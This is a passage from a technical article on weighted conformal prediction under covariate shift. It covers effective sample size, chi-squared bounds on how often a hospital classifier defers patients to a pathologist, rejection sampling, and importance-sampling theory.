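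A low effective sample size makes the coverage from any one calibration sample less predictable, though the coverage theorem still holds because it averages over calibration samples. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (Pournaderi and Xiang, 2024) illustrates the loss of predictability on four data sets with a target coverage of 80%. Coverage was far from the target more often with weighted conformal prediction under an artificial shift than with ordinary conformal prediction and no shift.

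Pournaderi calculates this variation for large samples. If scores are unrelated to weights, the standard deviation of coverage is about √(α(1 − α)/n_eff). At α = 0.1, that is 0.9 percentage points for an effective sample size of 1,000, 3 points for 100 and 6 points for 25.

Prediction sets can also grow under covariate shift. Zecchin, Hellström and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization and Informativeness of Weighted Conformal Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, use signal strengths at base stations to predict regions that should contain a radio transmitter. They use a variant of the weighted method that limits the average distance from the transmitter to the region. In the largest shift, one group of stations was off half the time in calibration and 90% of the time in deployment. The density ratio is then 1.8 or 0.2, which reduces 500 calibration examples to an effective sample size of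 about 305, and 100 examples to about 61. With 500 examples, the shift hardly changed the size of the regions, but with 100 it enlarged them considerably.

### A bound on the deferral rate

As the calibration set grows, n_eff/n approaches 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of Q from P, the average of (w(X) − 1)² under P. It is zero when there is no shift. The quantity 1 + χ² is also the mean density ratio among deployment inputs, which leads to a bound on the deferral rate:

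1. The system defers an input when w(x) exceeds Wα/(1 − α), which is roughly nα/(1 − α).
2. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean M exceeds a value c with probability at most M/c.
3. For a deployment input, the density ratio has mean 1 + χ². The deferral rate is therefore at most about (1 − α)(1 + χ²)/(nα).

At α = 0.1, the upper limit on the share of inputs deferred is nine divided by the effective sample size. The limit is about 10% for an effective sample size of 90 and about 1% for 900. A patient of weight 200 can therefore still appear when the effective sample size is 1,000, but such patients should be rare if the sample reflects the population.

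For normal distributions with equal variance, 1 + χ² is exp(δ²), where δ is the shift in standard deviations. With 1,000 calibration examples and α = 0.1:

| Shift | 1 + χ² | n/(1 + χ²) | Bound on deferral rate | Deferral rate by the rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 368 | 2.4% | about 0.001% |
| 1.5 | 9.5 | 105 | 8.5% | about 0.8% |
| 2.0 | 55 | 18 | 49% | about 9% |
| 2.5 | 518 | 2 | none | about 26% |

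The bound is loose because Markov's inequality has to hold even for the worst distribution with a given mean. In the lower rows, Kish's formula would usually give a higher value than n/(1 + χ²), since a sample of 1,000 rarely contains the inputs that contribute most to χ².

### When high scores fall on heavily weighted inputs

A better way of choosing the threshold can't remove the dependence on χ². Pournaderi considers rules that give every input the same threshold, assuming a bounded density ratio and a large enough calibration set. For any such rule, some score distribution makes coverage miss the target by at least 0.18 × √(α(1 − α)(1 + χ²)/n) in at least a quarter of calibration samples. If n/(1 + χ²) is 100 and α = 0.1, this lower bound is only about half a percentage point. The result doesn't directly cover the version with a placeholder, because its threshold changes with the input.

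Coverage can vary more than we would expect from the effective sample size if the patients with the highest scores also have the highest weights, because the threshold then depends on a few heavily weighted patients. Pournaderi shows that the relevant scale in this case is the average density ratio over the fraction α of deployment inputs where the ratio is highest.

In one of Pournaderi's examples, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration distribution and about 1% of the deployment population. The density ratio is about 21 for the subgroup and about 0.99 for everyone else. 1 + χ² is only 1.2, but at α = 0.05, the average ratio over the 5% of deployment inputs with the highest ratios is 5.2.

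With 5,000 calibration examples, effective sample size is about 4,200. If scores are unrelated to weights, coverage has a standard deviation of about 0.34 percentage points. If the subgroup has the highest scores, the standard deviation is about 0.69 points, the same as with about 1,000 equally weighted examples. Under a bound based on the maximum ratio of 21, the calibration set would count as only about 240 examples.

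Neither effective sample size nor the test-point share would flag this subgroup. The calibration set contains 2.5 of its members on average, but each new member has a share of only about 0.4%, so the system answers. Even if all of those answers were wrong, total coverage would fall by only about one percentage point. A hospital that cares about the subgroup has to count the subgroup's calibration examples separately.

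### When χ² is infinite

In later work, Pournaderi proves that the error in the weighted score distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if and only if χ² is finite, however high the maximum ratio is. At that rate, halving the error takes four times as many calibration examples.

When χ² is infinite, convergence is slower. Suppose the probability under P that the density ratio exceeds t falls roughly as t^(−p), with p between 1 and 2, and that scores are unrelated to the ratio at its most extreme values. The error then shrinks roughly as 1/n^(1 − 1/p). At p = 1.5, halving the error takes about eight times as many examples.

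The simulations by Ying and colleagues with narrow calibration distributions are of this kind. With a calibration variance of 4 and a deployment variance of 9, p is 1.8, and halving the error would take about five times as many examples. With a calibration variance of 1, p is only 1.125, and halving the error would take about 500 times as many.

The bound on the deferral rate is useless here because 1 + χ² is infinite, but the deferral rate still falls slowly as n grows. For the calibration distribution with mean −3 and variance 1, the rule of thumb gives a deferral rate of about 56% with 100 examples and about 37% with 10,000. Collecting more labels from the same source would therefore be an inefficient way to reduce deferrals.

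### Rejection sampling

In 2022, Park and colleagues proposed discarding some calibration examples instead of weighting them. If the density ratio never exceeds B, the procedure keeps each example with probability w(Xᵢ)/B. The remaining examples follow the deployment distribution, so the hospital can treat them as an ordinary calibration set. About n/B examples remain, which is at most n/(1 + χ²).

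In the subgroup example, rejection sampling leaves about 240 of 5,000 examples. The choice is random, so two analysts with the same data can get different prediction sets. Pournaderi tested a similar case with 5,000 calibration examples, in which the subgroup made up 2% of the deployment population. The standard deviation of coverage across calibration samples was 1.16 percentage points with rejection sampling and 0.36 points with a weighted threshold with a raised target.

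Rejection sampling does better when high ratios are common in deployment. For a smooth shift with a maximum ratio of about 4 and 2,000 calibration examples, it produced intervals 9.6% wider than the weighted method without a raised target, while Pournaderi's best weighted correction produced intervals 13.1% wider.

The method can also return every possible answer, but when it does, it does so for every patient. To ensure 95% coverage for 95% of calibration samples, it must keep at least 59 examples. With 2,000 examples and a maximum ratio of 51, it keeps about 39, and in Pournaderi's experiment it returned every possible answer in more than half of the runs. A hospital could treat this as a warning about the calibration set, but couldn't use it to choose which patients to defer.

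### Required sample sizes in importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates an average over one distribution by weighting a sample from another, so its theory applies to the calibration weights. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) uses 1 + χ² to give necessary and sufficient sample sizes for estimating averages of bounded functions. Coverage is one such average, since each prediction set either contains the answer or doesn't.

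In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) find that a much smaller sample is often enough. The required size is roughly exp(D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, provided that the logarithm of the density ratio doesn't vary too much between deployment inputs. According to *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016), the typical absolute error can be moderate even when an infinite χ² makes the mean squared error infinite.

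To adapt one of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples to the hospital, suppose each patient has 100 independent yes-or-no findings, each present in 50% of calibration patients and 70% of deployment patients. Then exp(D) is about 3,700, while 1 + χ² is about 2.8 million. With 1,000 calibration patients, the deferral rule at α = 0.1 would send more than 80% of deployment patients to a pathologist.

Chatterjee and Diaconis simulated this case and found that the usual variance estimate, computed from the sampled weights, stayed fairly small even when the importance-sampling estimate was badly wrong. The sample lacked the inputs with very high ratios, so its weights did not reflect them. They also proved that this variance estimate is unreliable in general, but left open whether normalised versions have the same flaw.

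Another of their examples shows that Kish's formula can fail in this way. Calibration inputs are equally likely to take any of N values, while slightly more than half of deployment inputs take the last value. With N = 100,000 and 1,000 calibration examples, there is a 99% chance that the sample misses that value. All the sampled weights are then equal, so Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 1,000, even though n/(1 + χ²) is about 0.04. The problem shows up in the test-point share as soon as an input with the last value arrives, because that input has 99% of the total weight.

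This advantage of the test-point share is fairly general. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) studies sequences of problems that may become harder as n grows. Its theorem implies that the estimate of total probability, which should equal 1, converges if and only if w(X)/n tends to zero for an input X drawn from deployment. This is equivalent to the test-point share tending to zero, and so to the deferral rate tending to zero at every α. A deferral rate that stays high as the hospital collects more data therefore indicates that the weights don't yet represent the deployment population.

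### Detecting gravitational waves

*Improving the Sensitivity of Gravitational Wave Detection with Weighted Conformal Prediction* uses effective sample size to judge whether weighting has worked. The study combines the outputs of four search algorithms to classify candidate events as signals or noise. It calibrates on about 1,000 simulated candidates and computes an effective sample size for each class. The smaller value determines a 99% band for how far coverage could differ from the target by chance.

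When the researchers artificially shifted the inputs, unweighted coverage fell outside the band and weighted coverage stayed inside it. They then tested the method on simulated data from a later observing run, after changes to the detectors and software. Weighting brought coverage closer to the target, but some of it remained below the band. They concluded that the difference between the runs was probably not a pure covariate shift.

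The band makes this a useful check, but less so when the effective sample size is low. With an effective sample size of 100 and a target of 90%, the band extends almost eight percentage points on either side of the target, so a real shortfall of five points could go unnoticed. The band may also be too narrow if high scores fall on heavily weighted inputs. The check needs labelled test data, which the hospital would have to collect. The study does not use effective sample size to decide which candidates to pass to a human.

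### A rule that uses both

A hospital can use effective sample size to decide whether to trust the calibration at all, and the test-point share to decide which patients to defer:

1. Before deployment, calculate effective sample size with Kish's formula. Also divide W by the average density ratio in a sample of unlabelled deployment inputs, and use the lower of the two values. The second calculation can reveal groups that are missing from the calibration set.
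2. Set a minimum according to how much variation in coverage is acceptable. If scores are unrelated to weights, an effective sample size of about 100 keeps coverage above 85% in roughly 95% of calibration samples when the target is 90%. If high scores might fall on heavily weighted patients, the minimum should be higher.
3. If the value is below the minimum, don't act on any of the prediction sets, including the finite ones. Collect more labels from the heavily weighted groups or pool data from other hospitals.
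4. If the value is high enough, send each patient whose share exceeds α to a pathologist and let the system answer the rest.

Effective sample size must be computed from uncapped density ratios, as must the test-point share. In the example with one calibration weight of 1,000, capping the ratios at 10 would raise the effective sample size from about 4 to 926 without adding any data.

A better remedy is to define the accepted region in advance so that it excludes the heavily weighted group. The other 999 examples then have equal weights, so the effective sample size rises to 999 for the patients the system still answers.
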